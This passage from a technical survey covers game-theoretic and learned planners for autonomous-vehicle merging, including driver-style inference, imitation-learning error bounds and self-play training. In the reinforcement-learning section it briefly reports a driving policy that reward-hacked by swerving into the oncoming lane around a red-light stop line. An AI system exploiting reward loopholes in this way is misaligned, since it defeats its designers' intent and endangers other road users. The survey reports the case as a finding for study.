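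*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (Imran, Peters and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by listing the alternatives first. Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if one can bend into the other without passing through an obstacle, so passing someone on the left and passing on the right are different classes. The planner finds the shortest path in each class for every robot and combines these paths into joint plans. It scores the plans for length, smoothness and crowding, then solves a potential game for each of the best few. A small penalty for changing class stops the robots from switching back and forth between plans. The paper cites an earlier method whose classes describe the order in which vehicles cross an intersection. That is closer to the merge, where the choice is whether to go in front or behind.

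In 100 simulated scenarios with three robots, the new method reduced the average time to reach the goal by 9% compared with a potential game that started from straight-line paths. The average closest approach rose from 2.06 to 2.53 metres. In a hardware test, a person walked unpredictably among two robots. The solver that started from straight-line paths crashed, while the new method found another way round.

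Computing each plan took an average of 22 milliseconds with three agents, 44 with four, 168 with five and 1,144 with six. To save time, the solver performs only one round of approximation per plan instead of continuing until it converges. With six agents, solving the games takes 183 of the 1,144 milliseconds, and most of the rest is spent listing and scoring the combinations. The standard deviation with six agents is over 2 seconds. Imran and colleagues accept that the method becomes intractable well beyond five agents.

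The method also gives up some realism. A potential game needs costs that fit one shared function, and here F is the sum of everyone's costs. The planner in effect assumes that the drivers will settle on an outcome that is good for the group, and Imran and colleagues leave asymmetric behaviour to future work. The planner also treats the other agents as stationary while it lists the paths. That is reasonable for robots with a top speed of 0.55 metres a second, but much less so for a car travelling at 20 metres a second.

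*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, the 2025 paper with the objection to Stackelberg leaders, presents a method that sacrifices speed instead. An outer search builds joint trajectories for all the drivers. For each candidate, an inner search checks whether any driver could do better by changing only their own trajectory, and discards the candidate if so. This allows realistic vehicle dynamics and avoids the local solutions in which Newton-type methods get trapped. The engineer can also specify which equilibrium to prefer, so the choice doesn't depend on a starting guess. Because a solution takes seconds on ordinary hardware, the method is better suited to checking a faster planner's answers offline than to planning the merge in real time.

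## Fitting the game to drivers who behave differently

Every solver in the previous section starts from known cost functions. On the ramp, the planner can measure the human's position and speed, but not how much the human minds braking or how small a gap he or she will accept. Engineers call a driver's lasting tendencies, such as desired speed, accepted gap, reaction delay and willingness to yield, a driving style. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* points out that the planner has to infer this style from motion, context and traffic rules. The engineer must choose the structure of the game, then the costs, then a way to revise the costs while the vehicle is moving.

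### Whether one driver leads

The solution to the merge table depends on whether the drivers decide at the same time or one commits first. *Choose Your Game Wisely* tests both assumptions on 11,879 interactions from six sets of trajectories recorded on motorways and city streets and at intersections and roundabouts. In each interaction, two vehicles were heading for the same stretch of road at about the same time, and at least one changed speed by an unusual amount compared with its own driving at other times.

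The method finds when each change begins by comparing a vehicle's speed with the speed it would have had if it had only followed its lane, slowing for bends and stop lines. A change begins when the two speeds differ by more than 0.3 metres a second for at least 0.4 seconds. If both vehicles' changes begin within 0.4 seconds of each other, the interaction counts as concurrent, which fits a Nash game. If one vehicle's change begins more than 0.4 seconds before the other's, the interaction counts as sequential, which fits a game with turns.

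Both patterns were common. Between 34% and 59% of interactions were concurrent and between 34% and 55% were sequential, depending on the dataset and the type of interaction. In most of the rest, only one vehicle changed speed. Merges were more often concurrent than sequential in five of the six datasets, and the exception, a set of German motorway recordings, contained only 63 merges. The order was stable in 80% to 100% of the sequential interactions, although "stable" allows the two vehicles to swap order once.

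A stable order in which one vehicle changes speed first does not establish that it is the leader, because it may be the one giving way. A human who lifts off the accelerator early to make room changes speed first but merges second. The study also checked whether the second vehicle responded to the first, and found a response in only about 41% of the pairs it could assess. In the other 59%, the second vehicle had already begun to change speed. These were not drivers who ignored each other, since the calculation leaves out pairs with no response at all. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is quicker than most people can react, so some of them were probably anticipation or a reaction to something else.

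*Choose Your Game Wisely* states that timing does not reveal how drivers reason, what they know or what they want. But its results make it hard to defend a planner that always uses one game structure. The same road layout produced different patterns in different datasets, so an engineer can't choose the structure from the map either. One solution is to treat the roles as unknown. The planner in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* estimates from the other car's motion whether its driver is acting as leader or follower.

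### Working backwards from motion to costs

A game solver takes costs and returns trajectories. An inverse game runs the other way: it takes observed trajectories and looks for the costs that would have produced them. Write θ for the unknown numbers in the human's cost function, such as a desired speed or a target lane. The usual method chooses

θ̂ = the θ that makes the observed motion most likely, if the drivers are at an equilibrium of the game with costs J_θ.

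This maximum-likelihood estimate is a single best fit, and Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* why relying on one is dangerous. When an oncoming car has just entered an intersection, its motion fits going straight and turning left almost equally well. A best-fit method may assign full confidence to "straight", while an experienced driver would stay wary of an aggressive left turn. A single estimate also ignores prior knowledge, such as how many drivers turn left at that junction.

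The engineer still has to decide what θ should contain. Researchers have described the differences between drivers in several ways, and these can lead to different predictions for the same merge.

**Social value orientation** is a measure from psychology of how a person weighs his or her own reward against someone else's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

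weighted reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward.

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0°, and a prosocial driver, who values both rewards equally, has an angle of 45°. An altruistic driver, who cares only about the other person's reward, has an angle of 90°. A competitive driver, who tries to maximise his or her lead in reward over the other, has an angle of −45°. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic.

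The same formula works on costs. Suppose the ego vehicle has committed to going. An egoistic human yields, as in the original merge game. A competitive human subtracts the ego vehicle's cost from their own, so going scores 100 − 100 = 0 and yielding scores 3 − 0 = 3. The competitive human goes, and the cars collide. The prediction changes from yielding to going at about −44°, so a small error in the angle can be the difference between a merge and a crash. Real drivers still want to avoid a collision when the other car's cost is equally high, which is a good reason to keep safety limits outside the weighted sum, as Schwarting and colleagues do.

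Their planner estimates the angle by generating a trajectory for each candidate value and favouring the values whose trajectories come closest to the human's. They tested this on 92 merges by human drivers recorded on a US motorway. Compared with a model that ignores interaction, a game between egoistic drivers reduced the squared position error by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%, so most of the improvement came from the angle.

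A single angle cannot capture every difference between drivers. In *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023), drivers also have hidden weights on their separate objectives. A driver who puts a high weight on avoiding control effort will probably hold a steady speed and ignore the merging car, which looks the same from the ramp as a driver trying to get there first.

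**Risk sensitivity** describes how drivers feel about uncertain outcomes. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, replace the expected cost with

R = (1/θ) log E[exp(θΨ)],

where Ψ is the driver's total cost, E is the average over possible outcomes and θ is now the driver's attitude to risk. As θ approaches zero, R becomes the ordinary average. A positive θ gives bad outcomes extra weight, and a negative θ plays them down.

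A driver can yield at a guaranteed cost of 3, or go and face a 3% chance of a cost of 100. Both options have an expected cost of 3. Going scores about 34 when θ = 0.05, so the driver yields, but it scores 0.6 when θ = −0.05, so the driver goes. The formula fails at extreme values of θ, where the cost becomes infinite.

Chandra and colleagues compute an aggressiveness score from how a car speeds, overtakes and weaves over five seconds, then convert the score to θ with a straight-line fit. When their planner assumed that every driver was risk-neutral, its error in the closest distance between the cars rose by 10%. The human drivers in these tests used a keyboard in a simulator, where a crash couldn't hurt them, so the conversion may not hold on a road.

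**Level-k reasoning** replaces equilibrium with a hierarchy of reasoning levels. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), a level-0 driver follows a simple fixed rule, and a driver at each higher level plans the best response to drivers one level below. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016), a level-0 driver facing an obstacle on the road brakes hard without thinking about the car behind. A level-1 driver expects the car behind to brake hard too, perhaps too late, and changes lanes instead.

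This simplifies computation, because each level is an ordinary planning problem and there is no need to choose between equilibria. But the predictions depend heavily on the rule for level-0 drivers. In the 2019 intersection model, a level-0 driver expects everyone else to yield. In the merge table, that driver goes, a level-1 driver yields, a level-2 driver goes, and higher levels keep alternating. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) instead has a level-0 driver who treats all other vehicles as stationary obstacles. "Level 1" therefore describes different behaviour in the two models, and an engineer can't use a driver's level estimated with one model in the other.

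**Noisy rationality** allows for mistakes. The chance that a driver chooses action a falls with its cost:

P(a) is proportional to exp(−β J(a)).

A large β describes a driver who almost always picks the action with the lowest cost, and β = 0 describes one who chooses at random. With β = 0.1, a human facing an ego vehicle that yields will go 62% of the time, because going lowers the cost by only 5. If the ego vehicle goes, the same human goes only 0.006% of the time, because going would then have a cost 97 higher than yielding. Schwarting and colleagues use a related rule, which judges each candidate angle by how far the observed trajectory is from the best one for that angle. The β rule models distraction poorly, because a driver looking at a phone doesn't become more careful when a crash would be severe.

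### A calibration on 819 vehicles

Researchers have often set these weights by hand or tested them on a single manoeuvre. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a full game to video recordings of evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Each driver has ten parameters, including desired speed, the weight on keeping a gap to the car in front, the weight on avoiding crossing traffic, and a delay in perceiving other cars. The solver is a variant of iLQGames, the Newton-type method from the previous section.

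The fitting procedure goes through all the drivers twice, adjusting one driver's parameters at a time. For each driver, it tries 28 sets of values, solves the whole game again for each set, and keeps a change only if it moves the simulated positions closer to the recorded ones. The fitted game reproduced the paths of 819 vehicles with a mean error of 1.00 metre, compared with 1.46 metres for SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator fitted in the same way.

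A planner that meets a stranger has no fitted parameters, so the harder test used 96 vehicles that Khakpour and colleagues had held back. Each received the average parameters for its type of manoeuvre and intersection. They compared the game with four alternatives:

- an independent model with the same cost terms, in which each driver uses predict-then-plan
- a cooperative model, in which all drivers minimise the total cost
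- SMIRL, which learns one reward function for all drivers from recorded driving
- SUMO.

The table gives mean position errors in metres. The last column covers all 819 vehicles, split into ten batches. The models predicted each batch using parameters from the other nine.

| | 96 vehicles, end point known | 96 vehicles, only route known | 819 vehicles, only route known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | 4.33 | 7.42 | 7.45 |
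| **Independent** | 4.41 | 7.79 | 7.78 |
| **Cooperative** | 4.09 | 7.91 | 7.77 |
| **SMIRL** | 4.16 | 8.03 | 8.38 |
| **SUMO** | 4.10 | 11.69 | 11.06 |

When the models were given each vehicle's final position, none differed significantly from the game in accuracy. When they were given only the route, the game was the most accurate. The most informative comparison is with the independent model, which differs from the game only in whether drivers anticipate each other's responses. In the 819-vehicle test, the game's error was 0.47 metres smaller for vehicles with another vehicle nearby and 0.07 metres smaller for the rest. So the game helps most when there are other drivers to respond to, but even then the gain is small compared with an error of more than seven metres. About 90% of the squared error was along the path, meaning that the errors were mostly in timing, partly because the recordings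 don't include the traffic lights.

The results also show that driving style is too personal for a planner to infer a new driver's perception delay from the type of junction. Among vehicles with others nearby, the median delay was 1.31 seconds, and including the delay significantly improved the fit. But giving new drivers the average delay for their group raised the prediction error from 7.42 to 7.66 metres, so Khakpour and colleagues set their delay to zero.

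Solving the game took 0.4 seconds for one vehicle, 1.9 for two, 5.2 for three and 10.4 for four. Khakpour and colleagues built the game for a traffic simulator, where a typical scene lasts about eight seconds and these times are mostly acceptable. On the ramp, solving the two-vehicle game would take 19 planning cycles.

### Weights that ordinary driving does not reveal

Khakpour and colleagues then checked which parameters the recordings had determined. For 120 of the vehicles, they varied one parameter at a time across its whole range, kept the others fixed, and measured whether the match with the recording got worse. The match clearly got worse when they varied the weights on speed and acceleration. In 71% of the vehicles tested, it did not get worse when they varied the conflict weight, which controls how strongly a driver avoids crossing traffic. Drivers in the recordings rarely came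 close enough for this weight to matter. Their predicted separation was typically 9 to 13 metres, and the conflict term fades beyond about 3 metres.

A fitting program will still return a number for such a weight, and it can look as trustworthy as the rest. To find out what the weight does, Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifted one vehicle in time so that the two would arrive within two seconds of each other. This gave 93 conflicts much tighter than any in the data. The game controlled both vehicles and replanned every half-second.

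With the conflict weight at 100, the vehicles collided in 43% of these conflicts. Raising it to 1,000 cut this to 12%, and braking became gentler because the vehicles adjusted earlier. The remaining collisions came from the contact barrier, a penalty for touching another vehicle, shaped as an ellipse around each car. This penalty had an upper limit, so when vehicles were nearly touching, braking added a larger penalty than contact did. Combining a stiffer, rectangular barrier with the higher conflict weight and a higher weight on steering effort reduced collisions to 0%.

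None of this made the predictions of ordinary driving less accurate. The data therefore fit a driver model that crashes in 43% of tight conflicts about as well as one that crashes in none of them. Khakpour and colleagues recommend estimating only the weights that recordings can determine and setting the others from safety and comfort targets. That works well for the ego vehicle's weights, but a safety target for the human's weights reflects how people should drive, so a planner that relies on it may wrongly predict that another driver will brake. The absence of crashes in 93 conflicts is also no guarantee of safety, since all the conflicts came from the same 12 pairs and both vehicles followed the game.

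### Updating the estimate on the road

Since averages carry so little information about a particular driver, the planner needs to learn from the one in front of it. Bayes' rule gives the standard method. Suppose a cooperative driver brakes in a given step with probability 0.8 and an aggressive one with probability 0.2, and the planner begins with even odds. The human doesn't brake. The chance of that is 0.2 for a cooperative driver and 0.8 for an aggressive one, so

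P(cooperative) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

After a second step without braking,

P(cooperative) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.68,

or about 6%. If the planner had begun with a 90% belief that the driver was cooperative, it would now be at 36%.

Each braking step shifts the odds the other way by the same factor of four. In the merge table, going is better only if the chance that the human fails to yield is below 3%. Suppose cooperative drivers always yield and aggressive ones never do. Starting from even odds, the planner then needs to see three braking steps in a row before going, because two steps lower the chance that the driver is aggressive to only 6%, while three lower it to 1.5%.

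The length of a step matters because a planner that updates every planning cycle reaches its 6% estimate in a fifth of a second, before most humans could have moved a foot to the brake. A perfectly cooperative driver with a delay of 1.31 seconds would look aggressive for 13 cycles. The model of each driver type therefore has to include the delay, so that neither type is likely to brake in the first second. The planner then correctly learns nothing during that second. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) uses an update rule with this property. The rule leaves the beliefs unchanged if all the driver models predict the same action, and otherwise raises the belief in the model that came closest to what the driver did. A small probing move can also reveal the difference between types sooner.

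Driving styles vary continuously, and "cooperative" and "aggressive" are only two points on that scale. A particle filter handles this by keeping many candidate values for θ and reweighting them as the human moves, but it needs an equilibrium for every candidate. ALGAMES averaged 14 milliseconds per plan in the three-car merge, so at that rate 100 candidates would take 1.4 seconds. Another filter needs only a few well-chosen candidates, but it can represent only one cluster of likely values. If a driver will either turn left or go straight, the filter's best guess may fall between the two, where no driver intends to go.

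Jain and colleagues do most of this work during training. They train a neural network on recorded interactions to propose values of θ, and a game solver turns each proposal into trajectories. Training adjusts the network until the trajectories match the recordings, so nobody has to label what each driver wanted. On the road, the network produces a range of plausible values without solving a game for each one. It can also use camera images, so a turn signal can narrow the range before a newly arrived car's movement reveals what its driver wants. In their tests, which included a realistic driving simulator, this method led to safer decisions than best-fit estimates did, with no loss of efficiency.

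### Several drivers of several types

If each of five drivers could be any of three types, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, each a separate six-car game. Solving them all would take 3.4 seconds even at 14 milliseconds per game, and a six-car game takes much longer than 14 milliseconds.

*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) avoids the multiplication by treating each type of each driver as a separate player. The five drivers become 15 players, and the ego vehicle is the sixteenth. Each driver type has one trajectory, the one the driver would follow if he or she were of that type. The ego vehicle minimises its average cost over all the types, weighted by their probabilities. The result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no player can lower its average cost by changing only its own trajectory.

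The reduction works because the collision costs involve only two vehicles at a time. The cautious version of one driver has to respond to all three versions of another, but it never has to consider all 243 combinations at once. There are 105 such pairs in this example. Huang and colleagues also prove that this is a potential game, with the shared function

F = Σ p(type) × own cost + Σ p(both types) × collision cost.

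The first sum runs over all the players, and the second over all pairs from different vehicles.

Solving this as one large problem would still take time proportional to the cube of the number of players. Huang and colleagues therefore split it up. Each player improves its own trajectory on a separate processor, exchanges a short summary with the players it might collide with, and repeats. These are the solve times they measured at an intersection with three vehicles, in seconds:

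| | 5 players | 13 players | 25 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **iLQGames** | 254 | over 600 | over 600 |
| **Potential game, solved as one problem** | 0.25 | 5.16 | 40.45 |
| **Split method, one process** | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.65 |
| **Split method, in parallel** | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The parallel version is close to the 100-millisecond cycle at 13 players, but it ran on a server with two large processors and used one process per player. In a laboratory test with small robots, planning took about 50 milliseconds on average.

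The method's speed depends on assumptions that fit some differences between drivers better than others. All drivers must share beliefs about each other's types. The collision cost between any two players must also be symmetric, so the method can't represent an aggressive driver who minds a near miss less than the other driver does. The driver types in the experiments differed mainly in preferred speed, which is compatible with a symmetric collision cost.

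Another option in heavier traffic is to stop tracking individual pairs. *Enhanced Mean Field Game for Interactive Decision-Making with Varied Stylish Multi-Vehicles* (Zheng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) represents the surrounding vehicles by their combined influence on each part of the road. It describes each driving style with seven numbers. For example, a conservative driver prefers to travel at 16 metres a second and takes 1.5 seconds to react, while a "super-aggressive" driver prefers 35 metres a second and reacts in 0.4 seconds. Computation grows only linearly with the number of styles. The method suits a stream of traffic better than the ramp, where the outcome depends on one particular driver.

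### When the driver model is wrong

When the planner's model of another driver is wrong, the error usually appears in the ego vehicle's own movements. If the model overestimates how cooperative the other driver is, the vehicle accelerates towards a gap and then brakes hard as the gap closes. Huang and colleagues produced this in simulation by assigning a probability of 51% to one driver type and 49% to the other, then making the less likely type the true one. A planner that used only the most likely type sped up and had to make an emergency stop in the merge, and it caused a collision at the intersection. The Bayesian planner, given the same probabilities, got through both safely.

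If the planner underestimates how much other drivers will cooperate, the vehicle waits while gaps open and close. A driver who made room then has to work out why the vehicle hasn't taken the gap. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* notes that others may misunderstand a driver who is too conservative or too aggressive, or find the behaviour annoying. Hesitation can also be dangerous. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of California crashes involving automated vehicles. In 57% of them, a human driver hit the automated vehicle from behind, often after it did something the driver had not expected.

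The simplest remedy is for the planner to keep updating its beliefs about the other drivers' types. Over 500 simulated intersection crossings, Huang and colleagues found that a planner that used only the most likely type came within 2.39 metres of another vehicle on average, compared with 2.83 metres for a Bayesian planner. When both updated their beliefs as they drove, the distances rose to 2.87 and 2.95 metres, so the simpler planner kept almost as far away as the Bayesian one. However, the other vehicles followed the equilibrium exactly, which makes them easier to predict than people.

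Updating can also make a planner overconfident. After ten steps without braking, the odds in the earlier example are about a million to one against a cooperative driver. If the human then notices the ego vehicle and begins to brake, it takes ten braking steps to return to even odds. An engineer can prevent this by never letting a type's probability fall below, say, 5%. Three braking steps are then enough to make cooperation the more likely explanation. Distelzweig and colleagues take a related precaution in BIBeR, which changes its plans more cautiously when confidence in a prediction is low.

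Contingency planning protects the vehicle while it is still unsure which type of driver it faces. The planner prepares one trajectory for each possible type, but all of them start with the same movements until a chosen branching time. On the ramp, the ego vehicle might accelerate gently for the next half-second, leaving room either to merge or to drop back. Huang and colleagues show that this planning problem is also a potential game, and their solver handled ten possibilities in 59 milliseconds, compared with almost 23 seconds for the earlier method they tested. But if the human does something that none of the types would do, every branch may be wrong, so the vehicle also needs a braking manoeuvre that doesn't depend on the driver model.

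## Training a learned planner and running it on the vehicle

A learned planner does most of its computation in advance, whereas a game-theoretic planner does its hardest computation on the road, in every planning cycle. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network over hours or days of computer time. The vehicle then only has to run the network, which takes about as long in a difficult merge as on an empty road. Engineers call the trained network a policy because it gives an action for every situation. The policy's behaviour on the ramp depends on the objective that training optimised.

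### Imitation learning

Imitation learning starts with recordings of human driving. For each moment in a recording, software extracts what a planner would have known, such as the map and the tracks of nearby cars, and pairs it with what the driver did next. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network's output resembles the driver's action. If o is the observation and a is the action, the usual objective is to minimise

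L(θ) = average of −log π_θ(a | o) over all the recordings,

where π_θ(a | o) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the human's action. A network that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

If the output is a whole trajectory, a simpler objective is the squared distance from the human's trajectory. This fails at the merge if half the recorded drivers merged in front of the other car and half merged behind it, because the network learns the average of the two paths, which runs through the other car.

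Diffusion planners avoid this averaging. During training, software adds random noise ε to a human trajectory, and the network learns to estimate the noise:

L(θ) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k, k, o)‖²,

where τ_k is the trajectory after adding noise of strength k. On the road, the planner starts from random noise and removes a little at a time over several rounds. The result tends to be close to one group of human trajectories or the other, and seldom in between. The last part of Alpamayo 1, which refines random actions in ten rounds, belongs to the same family of methods.

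### How small errors compound

A policy that matches the recordings well can still drive badly, because its own actions determine which situations it meets next. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of the situations that human drivers get into. One mistake leaves the ego vehicle half a metre to the left of where any recorded driver drove. The recordings contain no example of how to get back, so the next mistake is more likely.

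Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical worst-case bound. Over T steps with an error rate of ε, the policy makes at most T²ε mistakes on average. Eight seconds at ten actions a second is 80 steps, so with a 1% error rate the bound is

80² × 0.01 = 64 mistaken steps out of 80.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the quadratic growth in mistakes. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy then gets every later step wrong too, it makes T − t + 1 mistakes. Multiplying the two and summing over 80 steps gives about 25 expected mistakes, so 64 is an upper bound. When errors are rare, doubling the length of the drive still roughly quadruples the expected number of mistakes.

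The bound falls to uTε if the policy has the same 1% error rate in the situations its own driving leads to. Here u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the bound is 1 × 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 mistaken steps.

The advantage depends on the size of u. An expert can easily correct a drift of half a metre, but perhaps not a merge into a gap that is too short. Ross and colleagues note that u can grow in proportion to T, in which case the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without an extra assumption, such as a limit on u, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in T, even if it can consult the expert during training.

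To get training data from the policy's own situations, Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what he or she would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

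The third step takes the most work. A person has to judge thousands of situations that a good driver would never enter, and an early policy has to drive badly to produce them. An easier remedy is to shift the recorded car's position sideways in the data and train the network on a path back to the lane.

Steering and acceleration are continuous, which can make the problem worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic policy's error can be larger on the road than on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, 2 centimetres would become about a metre after 80 steps. The result holds even when small disturbances to the system die out on their own. Two vehicles that respond differently to steering can produce the same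 recordings, because the expert rarely strayed far enough to show the difference. The recordings then don't show which vehicle the learner is controlling, and a correction that steadies one can make the other swing wider.

The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how the vehicle responds, whereas engineers usually have a good model of a car. The proof also doesn't rule out several remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues show that copying works if the expert's recordings are varied enough. In their simulations, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain copying, and action chunking, which means predicting several actions and carrying them all out before using new observations, reduced the error further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with deliberately varied data. On the ramp,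 however, a planner that commits to eight actions at ten per second cannot respond to the human for 0.8 seconds.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation

Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded driver with a reward. The policy drives in a simulator, and training looks for the weights that maximise

E[Σ γ^t r_t],

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most of the systems below use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which repeats three steps:

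1. Run the current policy in thousands of simulated scenes, choosing its actions partly at random.
2. Compare the reward that followed each action with the estimate of a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward usually follows from that situation.
3. Make the actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can change the policy.

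The policy trains on the situations that its own actions produce, and the lower bound of 0.8 depends on this. It also trains to recover from mistakes that people would not make deliberately.

*DriveZero* (2026), a report by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a complete training method. Its driving policy, DriveRL, has 5.7 million weights. The policy loses 1 point of reward for a collision and at least 2 for leaving the road, and gains 0.5 for reaching its goal. At every step it also earns 1/110 of a point multiplied by six scores between 0 and 1 for such things as comfort, speed and distance from the kerb. Because the scores are multiplied together, a zero for any of them cancels the reward for that step, so the policy can't make up for speeding by staying neatly in its lane.

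The list has no penalty for running a red light. In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi team added one, and the violation rate fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. nuPlan does not count these violations, so the policy's scores on the benchmark also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, and an engineer tuning the reward to those scores would have removed the penalty.

A policy can also exploit a loophole in its reward, a behaviour called reward hacking. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia and penalised them for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The lines covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the policy had moved into the oncoming lane and driven round the end of the line.

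Differences between the simulator and the vehicle also cause problems. During training, Sisask and colleagues randomly made each simulated car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy had commanded, and they left this change out of the policy's inputs. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more realistic physics.

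DriveRL was trained on an even mix of scenes in which the other vehicles replayed recordings and scenes in which most of them followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). A replayed car never reacts, and an IDM car reacts only to what is in front of it. Neither makes room for a vehicle nudging in from a ramp, so a policy cannot learn from this traffic that human drivers sometimes do.

### Gigaflow and self-play

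In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other vehicles. These vehicles react to the ego vehicle because each copy is trained to reach its own goal, and their driving improves as the policy does. The objective is still the discounted reward, but every agent now maximises its own at the same time. Training may converge to a Nash equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed to.

Researchers measure later systems against work done in Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to run 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. One hour of computing produced 42 years of driving experience. The full training run took less than ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, on altered versions of eight synthetic maps. The policy had six million weights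 and was trained without human driving data, but it beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks, two of which start from recorded traffic. In Gigaflow, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, although the other drivers there were copies of itself.

If all the copies drove alike, the policy would learn to deal with only one kind of driver. Gigaflow avoids this by varying the reward. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum,

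r_i = Σ c_ij R_j, summed over the terms j,

with terms for reaching the goal, colliding, running a red light, braking hard and so on. The simulator draws the weights c_ij at random for each agent and gives them to the network as an extra input. One network therefore drives cautiously with one set of weights and runs red lights with another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a few agents would even drive against the flow of traffic.

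Sisask and colleagues use a version of this scheme whose numbers are simple enough to show how a driving style arises. A driver gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres a second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 20 metres a second, a driver with C = 1 loses 3, the reward for 12 waypoints. A driver with C = 0.05 loses 0.15, so it gains overall from a collision that gets it to the next waypoint.

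Each agent knows its own reward weights but not those of the others, so it has to drive safely without knowing who will yield. A planner that doesn't know θ, the numbers in the other driver's cost function, faces much the same problem. To use the agent on a road, the engineer sets its weights to those of a careful driver and does no further training. However, the method produces only driving styles that the reward terms can express, which excludes that of a driver who is looking at a phone.

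### Self-play in 2026

Several groups have since built faster and more varied versions. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that processes 1.3 million agent-steps a second on one server GPU and 2.8 million on eight. It takes real road layouts from driving datasets and fills them with random traffic, including parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Some of the moving cars follow hand-written rules, so the policy can't rely on everyone driving as it does. The policy has 3.5 million weights and scored 94.19 out of 100 on the standard nuPlan test with reactive traffic, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow. The difference is small, and a rule-based planner scores 92.13, which suggests the test has little room left to separate good planners.

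*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own physics and rewards. A vehicle's penalty for hitting a pedestrian, for instance, is twice its penalty for hitting another car. Gigaflow used the same vehicle physics for all road users, including pedestrians. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. SHRED's score fell to 0.604 when the team gave all three types of road user the same physics and rewards. The improvement therefore came from the differences between road users, not from more self-play. Training ran on 32 A100 GPUs.

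In *DriveZero*, the Xiaomi team compares self-play with training one vehicle alone and concludes that self-play had no consistent advantage. DriveRL averaged 93.01 over six nuPlan tests when only the ego vehicle learned. When the same policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles, the average was 93.11, and three other versions of self-play scored between 92.24 and 92.40. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the self-play runs had twice as many updates but a quarter as many simulated worlds.

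The team blames the benchmark, whose reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so better interaction does not improve the score. That is plausible, but it also means the benchmark cannot show whether the policy interacts better. Xiaomi nevertheless chose self-play for the version it runs on a small fleet of real cars, and has demonstrated that version on a crowded urban road.

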